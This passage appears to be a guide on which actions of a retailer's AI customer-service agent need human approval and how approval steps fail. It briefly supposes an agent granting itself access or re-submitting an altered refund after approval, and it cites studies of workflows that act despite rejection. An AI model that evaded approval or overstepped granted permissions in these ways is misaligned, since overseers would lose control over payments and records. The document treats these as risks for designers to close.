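| Reject a job applicant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enter a pay rise that a manager decided on | Controls over payroll, if material | No, as a person made the decision | Probably not |

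Even where the financial-control rules apply, the retailer can choose the method. For changes to supplier bank details, it could require a second person's approval, call the supplier on a known number or remove the agent's permission to make them. An auditor would ask whether the method works. Other laws or contracts may add duties in particular industries, as brokers' supervision rules do.

The retailer also remains responsible for changes that don't need human approval. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. For a refund, a delivery date or a corrected phone number, the retailer has to weigh the harm a mistake could do against the expense of having someone check.

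## Deciding which actions need approval

Before its agent goes live, the retailer should decide which actions need a person's approval, so that nobody has to decide while a customer waits. For each action, it should consider how much a mistake could cost, whether anyone can undo the action, whether its effects reach outside the company, whose rights it affects and how often the agent gets it wrong.

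Changes that look alike can lead to very different losses. A wrong digit in a customer's phone number may cause a missed call, but one in a supplier's bank account number may send a month's payments to a stranger.

Reversibility is harder to judge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count a change as fully restorable only if the system has kept the earlier value, whoever made the change can put it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the new value or acted on it. A new delivery date meets these conditions until an outside courier plans its route around it. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested default:

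| Class | Example at the retailer | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading an order | Act |
| Restorable | Editing an internal note | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known cost | Cancelling an order that staff can place again | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing someone's access rights | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer | Never act alone |

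Sorting actions this way takes judgement. When one of the two authors re-rated 148 tools with AI help, the new rating matched the draft rating for 75 tools and was more severe for 67.

An effect that leaves the company is hard to undo because other people act on it. The retailer can correct its own records after a mistaken email, but the customer will still have read it. But the last default in the table would require approval even for a dispatch notice, which is too strict for the retailer. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility doesn't replace a judgement of how serious the harm would be.

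Some mistakes do little harm to the company but a lot to someone else. If the agent wrongly refuses credit to a customer, the retailer loses one sale, but the customer may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The retailer should consider both losses when deciding whether a refusal needs approval. For some decisions, the law requires human involvement regardless of cost.

A model's error rate varies by action. Copying a date the customer typed is easier than deciding whether the kettle she describes is faulty.

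### A test for when review pays

These properties feed into a single test. Having a person review an action before it runs pays when

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·b

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average, and the right side is what review costs. The terms are:

- **p**, the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- **d**, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- **L**, the loss if a wrong action goes through
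- **c**, the cost of one review
- **f**, the chance that the reviewer blocks a correct action
- **b**, the cost of blocking a correct action

Suppose an AI agent at a US retailer gets 2 percent of its $40 refunds wrong. A reviewer would catch 60 percent of those errors and almost never block a correct refund, so f is near zero. Each review costs $2 but saves an average of only 0.02 × 0.6 × $40, or $0.48, so the refunds should go through without review.

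The agent also gets 1 percent of changes to suppliers' bank details wrong. Each error costs $80,000 on average, and a review costs $5. If reviewers catch the same 60 percent of errors, reviewing a change prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $80,000, or $480, so a person should review every change.

By the same test, when f is near zero, a review is worth its cost once L exceeds c/(p·d), which is about $167 for these refunds. The £100 limit in the retailer's third refund rule was only a placeholder. If a review costs £2, that limit is about right when the agent gets one in 30 refunds of that size wrong, but too low when it gets one in 50 wrong.

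The cost of delay matters most for small, urgent changes. Suppose a wrong delivery date costs £10, the agent gets 2 percent of dates wrong and a reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors. Review then saves 12 pence per change. But if one in 20 correct changes misses the courier's deadline while waiting for review, and that also costs £10, the delay costs 49 pence per change. The retailer would lose money on review even before paying the reviewers.

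The burden of review includes the reviewer's wages and, as *Queue & AI* (2026) adds, the delay that each review causes to other work waiting for the same person. A ten-minute check causes more delay on the busy last day of the month than on a quiet afternoon.

The catch rate depends on whether the reviewer has the means to find the error. A clerk who can ring the supplier on a known number may catch most wrong bank details, while one who sees only the agent's summary may catch almost none. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) describes a test with 360 wrong answers and enough capacity to review 144. Choosing answers by risk alone picked out nearly as many wrong ones as choosing them by how much a review could help. But a fixed procedure could repair only about 43 of the first group, compared with 102 of the second.

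Published versions of the test are usually simpler. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that an agent should ask for help when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. This is the same test, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake and never blocks a correct action. Under their rule, the $40 refund needs review if the agent is wrong more than 5 percent of the time. If the reviewer catches only 60 percent of mistakes, that threshold rises to about 8 percent.

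### Why the error rate and the loss are hard to know

The retailer can't take p from a published benchmark. The refund and order tasks that Sadon and colleagues ran, for example, were deliberately awkward, so the results are a poor guide to routine work.

A record without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, especially when errors are rare. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) uses the standard approximation that, after n independent trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Eighteen error-free runs are therefore compatible with an error rate of about one in six.

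This makes some reviews much easier to justify dropping than others. Reviewing the $40 refund costs more than it saves once the error rate is below about 8 percent, and 36 carefully checked refunds without a mistake would be enough to show that. For the bank change, the error rate would have to be below about one in 9,600. To show that, the company would need 28,800 changes without a mistake, which would take 120 years at 20 changes a month.

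An agent's estimate of its own chance of being wrong can be a poor guide to which actions need approval. FSI-AgentGov's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions* (2026), an unofficial framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, sends a case to a person when a confidence score falls below 0.7. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found such self-assessment unreliable in eight models. On average the models were right 75 to 80 percent of the time, while their estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76 to 97 percent. Some models tended to act even when they were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while others usually asked for help even when told that they had a 90 percent chance of being right.

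These were mostly small or older models, and current ones may estimate their own accuracy better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained one model to make the decision almost perfectly, but only when they gave it its likely accuracy. Without that figure, it chose correctly about 84 percent of the time. The retailer still has to measure p itself by checking a sample of the agent's real work.

Rare, very large losses make L hard to estimate. Suppose nine in ten wrong account numbers don't exist, so the bank rejects the payment and the mistake costs almost nothing. The rest belong to strangers, and each of those mistakes costs $800,000. The average loss is about $80,000, but if a company has seen ten such mistakes, there is about a one-in-three chance that all of them were harmless and that it would conclude wrong bank details hardly matter.

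The retailer rarely needs precise figures. The saving from reviewing the bank change is 96 times the cost of the review, so review is still worthwhile even if the estimate of p or L is ten times too high. Precision matters only when the saving is close to the cost of review, and a wrong choice then costs little either way.

### Changes to financial records

An agent can usually prepare draft entries without approval. A draft invoice or journal entry stays out of the accounts until someone posts it, so the only harm from a mistake is the time spent correcting it. This holds only if the person who posts the drafts reads them, because someone who posts 200 with one click is in effect letting the agent post them.

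Staff can reverse a wrong entry in the accounts by posting a second one, but by then someone may have used the wrong figure in a report. Routine entries that code can match to an order and a delivery are good candidates for automatic posting, while entries that depend on interpretation should go to a person. *How CFOs Can Govern the 'Black Box' of AI in Finance*, published by Workday, which sells finance software, would let agents clear reconciliations within preset thresholds. It keeps people involved in credit risk adjustments, major disclosures and decisions about when a sale counts as revenue.

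Refunds and credits both return value to a customer, but a refund sends money out immediately. The retailer can cancel a store credit until the customer spends it, so it could reasonably set a higher automatic limit for credits. It should still count refunds and credits towards the same running total.

A write-off records that the company no longer expects to collect a debt. Although no money moves, staff stop chasing the debt and reported profit falls. An employee who pockets a customer's payment can also hide the theft by writing off the debt, so that nobody asks the customer for it again. Clearing leftover balances of a few pence can be automatic, but anything larger should need approval from someone who doesn't handle customers' payments.

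Approval thresholds based only on an amount, such as £1,000, don't catch changes to bank details, because the change itself moves no money. FSI-AgentGov avoids this problem by requiring review of certain kinds of change, such as a new account owner, whatever their value.

An earlier mistake can become a loss once a payment is made, because money can be hard to recover from the wrong account. FSI-AgentGov requires review of every wire transfer and every transaction above $25,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays approved suppliers under limits of $5,000 and $25,000. A payment beyond the agent's own authority goes to a manager, and one above $25,000 also needs a second approver. The manager's approval covers only that payment and doesn't raise the agent's limit.

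Lonkar recommends that companies keep their existing approvals for payments. This is sensible, since a company that required two signatures for a large payment before it had an agent has no reason to require fewer now.

A closed period is a month or year for which the finance team has finished the accounts. Changing it can alter figures that managers, lenders or investors have already used. The agent should have no way to post to a closed period, even if someone approves it in the conversation. If the agent finds an error in one, it can draft a correction in the current period for an accountant to consider.

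### Messages to people outside the company

Routine notices, such as "your parcel left our warehouse today", can go out without approval if code fills a fixed template from the order record, because the model then cannot add a promise. A wrong notice may annoy a customer, but that harm is too small to justify reviewing thousands of notices a day.

Replies that make promises are different, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but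 Air Canada refused the reduction.

The tribunal interpreted Air Canada's denial of liability as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

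One small-claims decision settles little, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. Later developments support the same conclusion. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, held two doctors responsible for their company's chatbot, which had allegedly described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, though it allowed an appeal. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

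If the retailer's agent gets 2 percent of its promises wrong and a reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors, reviewing a promise worth C$650 saves about C$8 on average, which is probably more than a short review costs. But the retailer can't afford to review every reply to find the few that contain promises. It is cheaper to answer policy questions with text staff have already approved, and to hold a reply for review only if it offers money, a deadline or an exception to policy.

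Quotes and contract terms carry a similar risk. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses apparent authority, a legal principle under which a company can be bound when its conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on its agent. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer-service role may well appear to have that authority. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents like human ones, whose signatures on a contract bind their employer.

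Suppose a hotel asks for 200 kettles and the agent quotes £29 each instead of £39. If the hotel can hold the retailer to that price, the mistake costs £2,000. A quote can go out automatically if code copies the price straight from the price list, but a discount or a changed payment term should need approval.

A small mistake in a bulk email can be expensive because it reaches every recipient. Suppose an email to 50,000 customers contains the wrong discount code, and 2 percent of them use it at a cost of £10 each. The retailer loses £10,000. If the agent gets 1 percent of such mailings wrong and a reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors, each review saves an average of £60. One person can check the message and recipient list for the whole mailing, so this is among the most worthwhile of the reviews listed.

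### Salaries, deletions and permissions

An authorised person should approve every salary change, because a mistake directly affects the employee. If the agent underpays her, she may miss a rent payment. If it overpays her by £50 a month for a year, the company may have to ask her to repay £600 that she has already spent. After approval, the agent can enter the new salary, provided that code checks the entry against the approved figure.

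The seriousness of a deletion depends on whether the company can restore the record. Archiving a duplicate customer record is usually harmless, but permanently deleting one can remove evidence that the company needs for a dispute or must keep by law. The retailer should let its agent archive records and reserve permanent deletion for staff.

Permission changes can disable other controls. If an agent can grant itself access to supplier accounts, only its own choice keeps it out of them. Waghmare and Sufi would have a person approve each change of access. The retailer should go further and forbid the agent from changing its own permissions, because an approver may not realise what a new role allows. An agent that serves staff could still forward an employee's access request to the person who normally decides it.

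### Small actions that add up

The retailer's refund rules already include cumulative limits, because a cap on single actions still allows many actions just below it. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between software agents, lists repetition, splitting and timing as ways valid payments can exceed the intended spending. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if an agent treats each item in a damaged delivery as a separate refund.

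*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, combines a cap on each transaction and a review of first payments with daily, weekly and monthly totals. Two details of its design are useful to the retailer:

- **The totals roll forward.** If a daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can use all of it at 11.59 pm and again two minutes later. A limit on the past 24 hours prevents this.
- **Pending requests count.** If a customer with a £100 limit makes two £60 requests at once, on different orders, the total has to include the first while it is in progress. Otherwise both pass.

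The retailer also has to decide what counts as one customer when it adds up a total. Kurady and colleagues point out that a total is wrong if one party appears under several names or accounts. A customer with three email addresses could have three limits. The retailer could add limits by delivery address and payment card, although people who share a house would then share a limit.

A limit on the agent's total refunds caps the loss from a fault that affects many customers at once. The retailer makes 400 refunds a day, averaging £39 each, for a total of £15,600. If the agent must stop for approval when refunds over the past 24 hours reach £25,000, a fault that doubles every refund would cost the retailer about £9,400 at the usual volume before the agent stopped.

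Small, repeated errors can stay below all of these limits. Suppose that after a change of wording, the agent starts refunding £5 of postage on every return, though the retailer doesn't normally refund postage. This costs £2,000 a day, but the daily total rises only to £17,600 and no single refund is worth reviewing in advance. Anyone who checked 20 refunds that evening would notice the problem.

### Approving everything, setting a threshold or checking afterwards

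Companies differ in how many AI actions they require people to approve. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports a July 2026 survey of 518 US executives for Zapier, which sells automation software with an approval feature. At 26 percent of their companies, people approve every AI action that they can feasibly review. At 29 percent they approve most actions, and at 30 percent only high-stakes ones. The remaining 15 percent require no approval. All the companies had a formal policy on AI, so they may be more careful than average.

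Companies that approve every action can catch mistakes that no rule anticipated, and they always know who allowed a change. Reviewing everything makes sense in an agent's first weeks, when nobody knows its error rate, but it gets expensive over time. At the US retailer's error and catch rates and £2 a review, reviewing all 400 daily refunds would cost £800 a day and prevent about £187 in wrong refunds. It may also make reviewers careless. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people approve by reflex.

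Requiring approval only above a threshold saves reviewers' time for the actions that matter most. Salesforce's *From Flows to Decisions* recommends that human review be "targeted and contextual, not constant". Singapore's framework for agents, published by its media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives "high-stakes or irreversible actions" as examples of what should require approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a simple rule in which the agent asks for approval if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. This rule is easier to apply than the cost test, but it makes the agent ask before every email, because sending one is irreversible.

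Harmful actions can fall below an approval threshold. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded runs by an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 runs of ordinary work, requiring approval for every write would have produced 1,895 requests, compared with 1,087 if only high-severity actions needed approval. But in 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, the high-severity rule would have held nine of those actions for approval, while the rule covering every write would have held 18. Nobody approved or refused any actions in this exercise, so it shows how often each rule would require approval but not how much harm it would prevent.

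The third approach is to let the agent act and check a sample of its work afterwards. FSI-AgentGov recommends this for lower-risk work, with samples of 5 or 10 percent. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises Anthropic's research, Anthropic holds that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action. The same summary reports that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls Anthropic studied were irreversible. But about half of the agent activity was software engineering, and a customer-service agent that sends emails would probably take irreversible actions much more often.

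Sampling takes little staff time, never delays a customer, and measures the error rate, p. If staff check 20 refunds a day for 30 days and the true error rate is 2 percent, their sample will contain about 12 wrong refunds. If they catch only 60 percent of these, they may find just seven, so the measured rate will be too low unless they check carefully. Because staff check refunds after they are made, sampling comes too late to stop a payment from going to a stranger.

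Reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the harm from a single action is below the cost of checking it, because later actions may build on an earlier mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that total cost is lowest when the share of actions left unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh). Here c is the cost of checking one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how quickly that harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. When h is a third of c and β is about 1.3, the unreviewed share is 78 percent, so people should review about a fifth of actions. These inputs are only illustrative, and the retailer would struggle to measure β.

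Gillespie writes that companies that approve everything get no better output than those that approve only high-stakes work, but gives no figures comparing them. In the same survey, 38 percent of executives said that using AI tools without human review had already harmed their company. Among executives at companies that had experienced AI-related problems, 49 percent thought their workplace had too much oversight, compared with 9 percent at other companies. Heavy review may have failed to prevent those problems, or the companies may have added it afterward.

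In the survey, regulation was the most common basis for deciding what needs approval, at 66 percent, followed by reversibility at 52 percent and dollar value or business impact at 49 percent. Among executives, 79 percent would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, but only 60 percent would let it approve a budget item under $1,000. That ranking is questionable, since a customer record may contain bank details or a delivery address.

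The retailer can combine these approaches. It should approve every write for the first few weeks, then move to thresholds once it has measured the error rates, and keep checking a sample of everything that runs automatically. It should keep requiring approval for irreversible, high-value actions however good the agent's track record is, for the reason given in the bank-details example. Unclassified actions should also go to a person, as in Huang and Zhou's design, where only listed actions run without approval.

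### The retailer's list

The table applies these criteria to the retailer's customer-service agent. "Forbidden" means the agent can't take the action at all, although staff may. The limits are starting points that the retailer should revise once it knows its own error rates.

| Action | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the verified customer's orders | Automatic | Changes nothing |
| Move a delivery to a date the courier offers | Automatic | A delay would cost more than most mistakes |
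| Change the delivery address on an order worth up to £100 | Automatic | The possible loss is small |
| Change the delivery address on a more valuable order | Approval | The goods could go to a stranger |
| Refund a recent order, up to the price paid and £100 per customer in 30 days | Automatic | Review would cost more than it saves |
| Make a refund that exceeds the £100 total or comes after 30 days | Approval | The loss is larger, or the case needs judgement |
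| Refund more than the customer paid | Forbidden | Never correct |
| Send a delivery notice from a template | Automatic | Code supplies the contents |
| Answer a policy question with approved text | Automatic | Staff have already checked the wording |
| Offer a discount, compensation or an exception to policy | Approval | The retailer may have to honour it |
| Send one message to more than 50 customers | Approval | One check covers every recipient |
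| Edit a supplier's bank details | Forbidden | No customer needs it; a finance agent that does should need approval |
| Write off a debt, change a salary or post to a closed period | Forbidden | Outside this agent's job |
| Permanently delete a record | Forbidden | Staff may be unable to restore it |
| Change permissions, including its own | Forbidden | Could remove every other limit |

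## How an approval step works

Four actions on the retailer's list have to wait for a person. One is a refund that takes a customer's total above £100 in 30 days, such as the £30 lamp refund to a customer who had already received £85 that month. For that refund, the approval step goes like this:

1. **The agent proposes the refund.** It calls the refund action with the order number, £30 and the reason "arrived scratched". The rule check returns PROMPT.
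2. **The platform stores the proposal and pauses.** It saves the exact parameters and the facts that the rule check used. No money moves.
3. **The platform chooses an approver.** The request goes to the customer-service supervisors.
4. **A supervisor sees the record before and after.** Refunds on the order would go from £0 to £30, and the customer's total for the month from £85 to £115.
5. **He decides.** He can approve the refund, reject it or, on some platforms, change the amount.
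6. **The system checks again and pays.** Code confirms that nothing important has changed, then runs the stored refund.
7. **The system logs the decision and returns the result to the agent**, which tells the customer.

### A pause that really stops the action

*Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes three mechanisms that teams call human approval. The first is a card in a Teams chat, with no workflow waiting for a reply. The second is a yes-or-no value that the calling software sets itself. In the third, the run stops before the action and resumes only when an identified person decides. Only the third can hold back an action such as a lamp refund, because it stops the run.

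AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon's advice to its cloud customers, explains one way to pause a workflow for human approval. The workflow issues a token and stops, and a separate application shows the request to a reviewer. The workflow continues only when that application sends the token back with a decision.

The agent must also have no other way to pay. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues point out in *Guarded Commits* (2026) that an agent may hold the credential for an action while a person reviews it elsewhere, so the agent can act without approval. In their design, only a small separate program holds the credential, and it acts only when there is a matching approval record. Their test, which reconstructed records from past work, shows that the design is feasible but not that it beats existing approval systems.

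Some workflows pause for approval but carry out the action even when the reviewer rejects it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 59 public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, each with an approval and with a rejection. Four carried out the action after the rejection. Three did not check the reviewer's answer before replying to a customer, queueing a video or publishing a post. The other followed its rejection path, but that path wrote "Approved" in the record. An inspector who checked only that an approval step was present would have passed all four. The retailer should reject a test refund and then check that no payment went out.

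Approved work can also get lost. In Deng and colleagues' tests, CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded every approval but failed to restart the approved step in half of 672 cases. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals came back in a single reply. The tests repeated a small set of tasks under conditions likely to cause faults, so they show that these faults exist but not how common they are.

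A model can also leave approved work unfinished. Three models were given retail changes to carry out after approval and left 7 of 300 unfinished, although none made a change that the reviewer had rejected. One model had approval to cancel two orders, but it cancelled the first and then asked again about the second. In another case, the model reasonably asked again because it had found a price difference.

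The retailer can avoid most of these failures by having the platform run the stored refund, so the model doesn't have to propose it again. The retailer should also keep a list of approved actions that haven't run yet. When Deng and colleagues added such a list to GPT-6.1-Sol's prompt, the model completed all 150 runs, compared with 142 on the same tasks without it. The test included too few tasks to rule out chance as the reason for the gain.

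### What the approver needs to see

A prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" gives the supervisor nothing to check. Surapani and colleagues add that it doesn't show how much authority the supervisor is lending the agent.

*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes a better approval prompt, built for a chat assistant that can rename conversations and change settings. A card names the item, shows the old and new values where available, and has an explicit accept button. For a bulk change, the card lists every item. The old value matters most for something like a delivery address, because a supervisor who sees only the new address can't tell that it is 200 miles from the customer's usual one.

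The supervisor also needs to know why the system held the request. A £30 refund for a scratched lamp looks routine unless the card also shows the £85 in earlier refunds.

An approval request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send an auditor a file called report.csv, which it built from raw data the user had told it not to share. The paper proposes showing the approver the combined effect of all the steps alongside the user's original restriction. It acknowledges that such a summary has its own risks, and an obvious one is that the summary may be wrong.

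AWS advises companies to save the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences before they notify the reviewer, and to highlight the facts that matter most. Code should write the key facts, because an agent that had entered £300 by mistake could still describe the refund as £30. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), the controlling software writes the approval request from the proposed action and the current record, and the agent does not write any of it.

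An approver who can edit the values can correct a request that is nearly right instead of rejecting it. Dataiku's *Human approval* describes an option to change the inputs of a call awaiting approval, which would let the supervisor reduce the refund from £30 to £15 for a lamp with one small scratch. The edited refund should go through the rule check again, because people can mistype amounts. The agent also needs the new figure, or it will tell the customer to expect £30.

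### Why a customer can't approve her own refund

If the platform asked the customer to approve the refund instead, she would say yes because she requested the money. She might also say yes if the agent proposed £390 for a £39 kettle. Her answer is a confirmation, and it gives the retailer no control over what it pays.

Confirmation still helps catch mistakes that would harm the person confirming. Workato's *User confirmation* gives the example of a model updating the wrong ticket after a conversation mentions two ticket numbers. A customer with two recent orders would probably notice if the agent were about to cancel the wrong one. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation for cases where text from an outside source leads the agent to propose something the user never wanted. An employee who confirms her own request can likewise catch the agent's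 misunderstandings, but the step doesn't protect against her own bad decisions.

The platform also has to decide what counts as approval. *Concordat* (2026) makes write actions available only after the customer has explicitly agreed to the exact action described. Its simulated customers were in a hurry and said things like "just do it", which the agent had to treat as no answer. This rule is irritating when the change is as minor as a new delivery date, but "just do it" may refer to a different change from the one the agent is about to make. Under *Authorization Closure Graph*, a customer who gives her reason for cancelling hasn't yet agreed to the cancellation either. An approval button next to the details of the change avoids most of this ambiguity.

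### Sending the request to a second person

For sensitive transactions, the approver shouldn't also control the request. Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* describes two options for its customer-records platform. With "self-confirmation", the user chatting with the agent confirms the action. With "delegated approval", which is the default, the request goes to people in a chosen role. Choosing a role is usually better than naming one supervisor, who will sometimes be away.

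Microsoft's Copilot Studio has two steps for involving other people. The first, request for information, emails a form to one or more people and pauses the workflow until someone replies. The form can ask for text, numbers, dates or a choice from a list, and later steps can use the answers. According to Microsoft's *Human in the loop*, only the first response counts, so if the retailer sends the form to a team that includes the requester, her answer could be the one used.

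The other step, multistage approval, passes a request through several people. The retailer could use it for large refunds. A customer-service supervisor would decide first, and if the amount was above £500, the request would then go to a finance manager. By default, a rejection at the first stage ends the process. Under Microsoft's *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)*, a company can't assign the same approver to two stages. That rule doesn't stop requesters from approving their own requests, so the builder has to prevent this.

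A stage may also have no human approver. Microsoft lets builders add "AI approvals", in which a model approves or rejects the request using the company's criteria. This may be a helpful first filter, but no person has approved a refund that passes only an AI stage.

According to Microsoft (2025), a builder can also give the agent the request for information as a tool, which the agent triggers when the workflow calls for it. This suits an agent that is missing a fact, but it is a poor safeguard for payments. The refund action itself has to require the approval, because a model that detects no problem may not trigger the request.

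### If the record changes during the wait

While the lamp refund request waits, the customer phones and a clerk refunds her by hand. The supervisor, whose screen loaded before that refund, then approves the request. Without another check, the retailer refunds £60 for a £30 lamp.

Deng and colleagues tested a similar case in which a bank transfer was approved on the condition that a reserve stay in the account. Another payment then broke that condition. Agno, an agent framework, still made the transfer in all four such cases with each of three models.

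To remedy this, *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes cancelling an approval when the relevant facts, policy or authority change, and checking again just before the action runs. For the lamp refund, the code would lock the order, read it again and rerun the retailer's three rules. Rule 2 would now return DENY because the customer already has her £30, and an approval should never override a DENY. If nothing had changed, rule 3 would still return PROMPT because her total would still exceed £100, and the code would look for an approval of this exact refund to satisfy it.

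The retailer has to decide which field changes cancel an approval, because rerunning the rules won't catch every change that matters. Suppose the customer has received another £60 for a different order since the supervisor approved the lamp refund. The rules still allow the refund, but the supervisor agreed to a monthly total of £115 and it would now be £175, so he should see the request again. A new note to the driver shouldn't require another approval.

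Researchers disagree about what should happen if the company changes its rules during the wait. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the rules that applied when the transaction began, which makes the decision easier to reconstruct. Bhadane and colleagues would cancel the approval. For refunds, the retailer should apply the current rules, since it probably had a reason to change them and a second review costs only a couple of pounds.

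A short expiry time helps, but it can't replace the fresh check. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed decisions in five simulated systems that adjust their own settings. After the same number of steps, the share of verdicts that would have changed ranged from 5 to 48 percent, so age alone was a poor guide to whether an approval still held. The paper also calls for a planned fallback when an approval expires.

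### If a different action runs

The action can change after the supervisor has seen it. For example, the agent might propose the refund again after the approval, this time for £300. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related fault in its author's own approval queue. The software built the command without validating it, which weakened the link between what the reviewer saw and what ran.

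In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a design for agents that manage cloud software. It ties each approval to a hash of the action and its parameters. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code, so a £300 refund won't match an approval for £30. If the approver edits the request, the system records the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can run.

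An action that matches the approved parameters can still have side effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with approval to mark an invoice as paid. The database makes that change but also runs a built-in routine that creates a notification nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds database changes before they become permanent and cancels them if they differ from what the approver accepted. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change the researchers introduced and let every correct one through. It can't undo an email or payment that has left the database's control, so in those cases it halts the steps that follow.

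### If one approval pays twice

The refund system pays £30, but its reply to the agent gets lost, so the agent tries again. Unless something marks the approval as used, the customer may get £60.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each approval record produces a unique key that is sent with the payment request. If the request is repeated, a payment system that supports such keys doesn't pay again. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the action starts. If the system then crashes, the approval stays used even though the money may not have gone out. Someone then has to check the payment before asking for a new approval, which causes a delay but is better than paying twice.

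The agent might also obtain a second approval for the same refund. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that a system tracking only used approval tokens will accept a new token for the same action. The retailer's second rule would block a repeat of the full £30 refund, because the total would exceed the price of the lamp, but it would allow a £10 partial refund to be paid twice. Closing the return case after the first payment would block both repeats.

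### If nobody answers

An approval request needs a deadline and a planned outcome if nobody answers in time. Under Creatio's default settings, a user has 5 minutes to confirm an action. If the user doesn't answer, the request goes to an approver, who has 60 minutes. If the approver doesn't answer either, the agent receives a refusal and continues without running the action. AWS recommends alerting a second reviewer or a manager, and usually blocking the action if nobody responds.

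A one-hour deadline is too short for some requests and too long for others. The lamp refund could wait until Monday, but if the request arrived at 6 pm on Friday, it would expire before anyone saw it. A change of delivery address is useless once the courier has collected the parcel. The retailer should count refund deadlines in working hours and base deadlines for address changes on the collection time.

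The agent should also distinguish an expired request from a rejected one. If a refund request expires, the agent can truthfully tell the customer that a supervisor hasn't reviewed it yet, which leaves the case open. Telling her that the retailer refused the refund would be wrong, since nobody made that decision.

### Approval for the session

Microsoft (2026) describes a Copilot Studio feature that lets builders require approval for individual tools. The person who receives the request can approve it, deny it or "approve for the session". The last option saves clicks, but it may cover actions that nobody has seen. If it applies to every later use of the refund tool, a clerk who chooses it for a £30 refund also approves the next 20 refunds in that session, whatever their amounts.

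Surapani and colleagues make a similar objection to a single consent screen at the start of a workflow, because it doesn't let anyone stop a later call. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work if each one covers only a specific command, parameter range or resource, and if someone can review and withdraw it. It advises against approvals that cover all future actions of a type. For riskier actions, it would either rule out standing approvals or require periodic reconfirmation.

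For the retailer, a reasonable standing approval might cover refunds of up to £20 on orders from one damaged lorry, until 5 pm that day. This is a temporary business rule, so the retailer could add it to the rule check, where other people can see it.

### When no user is present

Agents that run on a schedule need another arrangement because no user is present to confirm their actions. According to Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation*, its scheduled workplace agents can't complete write actions by default, but an administrator can turn on a setting that lets these actions run without review. The setting covers a whole pack of actions, so turning it on to let an agent post comments may also let it close tickets. Glean advises creating a separate pack for the actions that may run without confirmation and disabling destructive ones.

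Companies can often send an agent's requests to a queue for later approval. A finance agent could match invoices overnight and leave the payments for a manager to approve at 9 am. AWS recommends a separate approval process like this for background work, and asking the user to confirm in conversations where the user is also the right approver.

### How the products compare

The products differ most in whether anyone other than the user can approve. In ServiceNow's supervised mode, a builder can name a "support user" to review and authorise the agent's work, and the workflow waits for that person, according to *Use an AI agent action*. In Salesforce's Coworker, employees confirm their own requests.

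| Product | Who approves | What they see | Can they edit? | With no user present |
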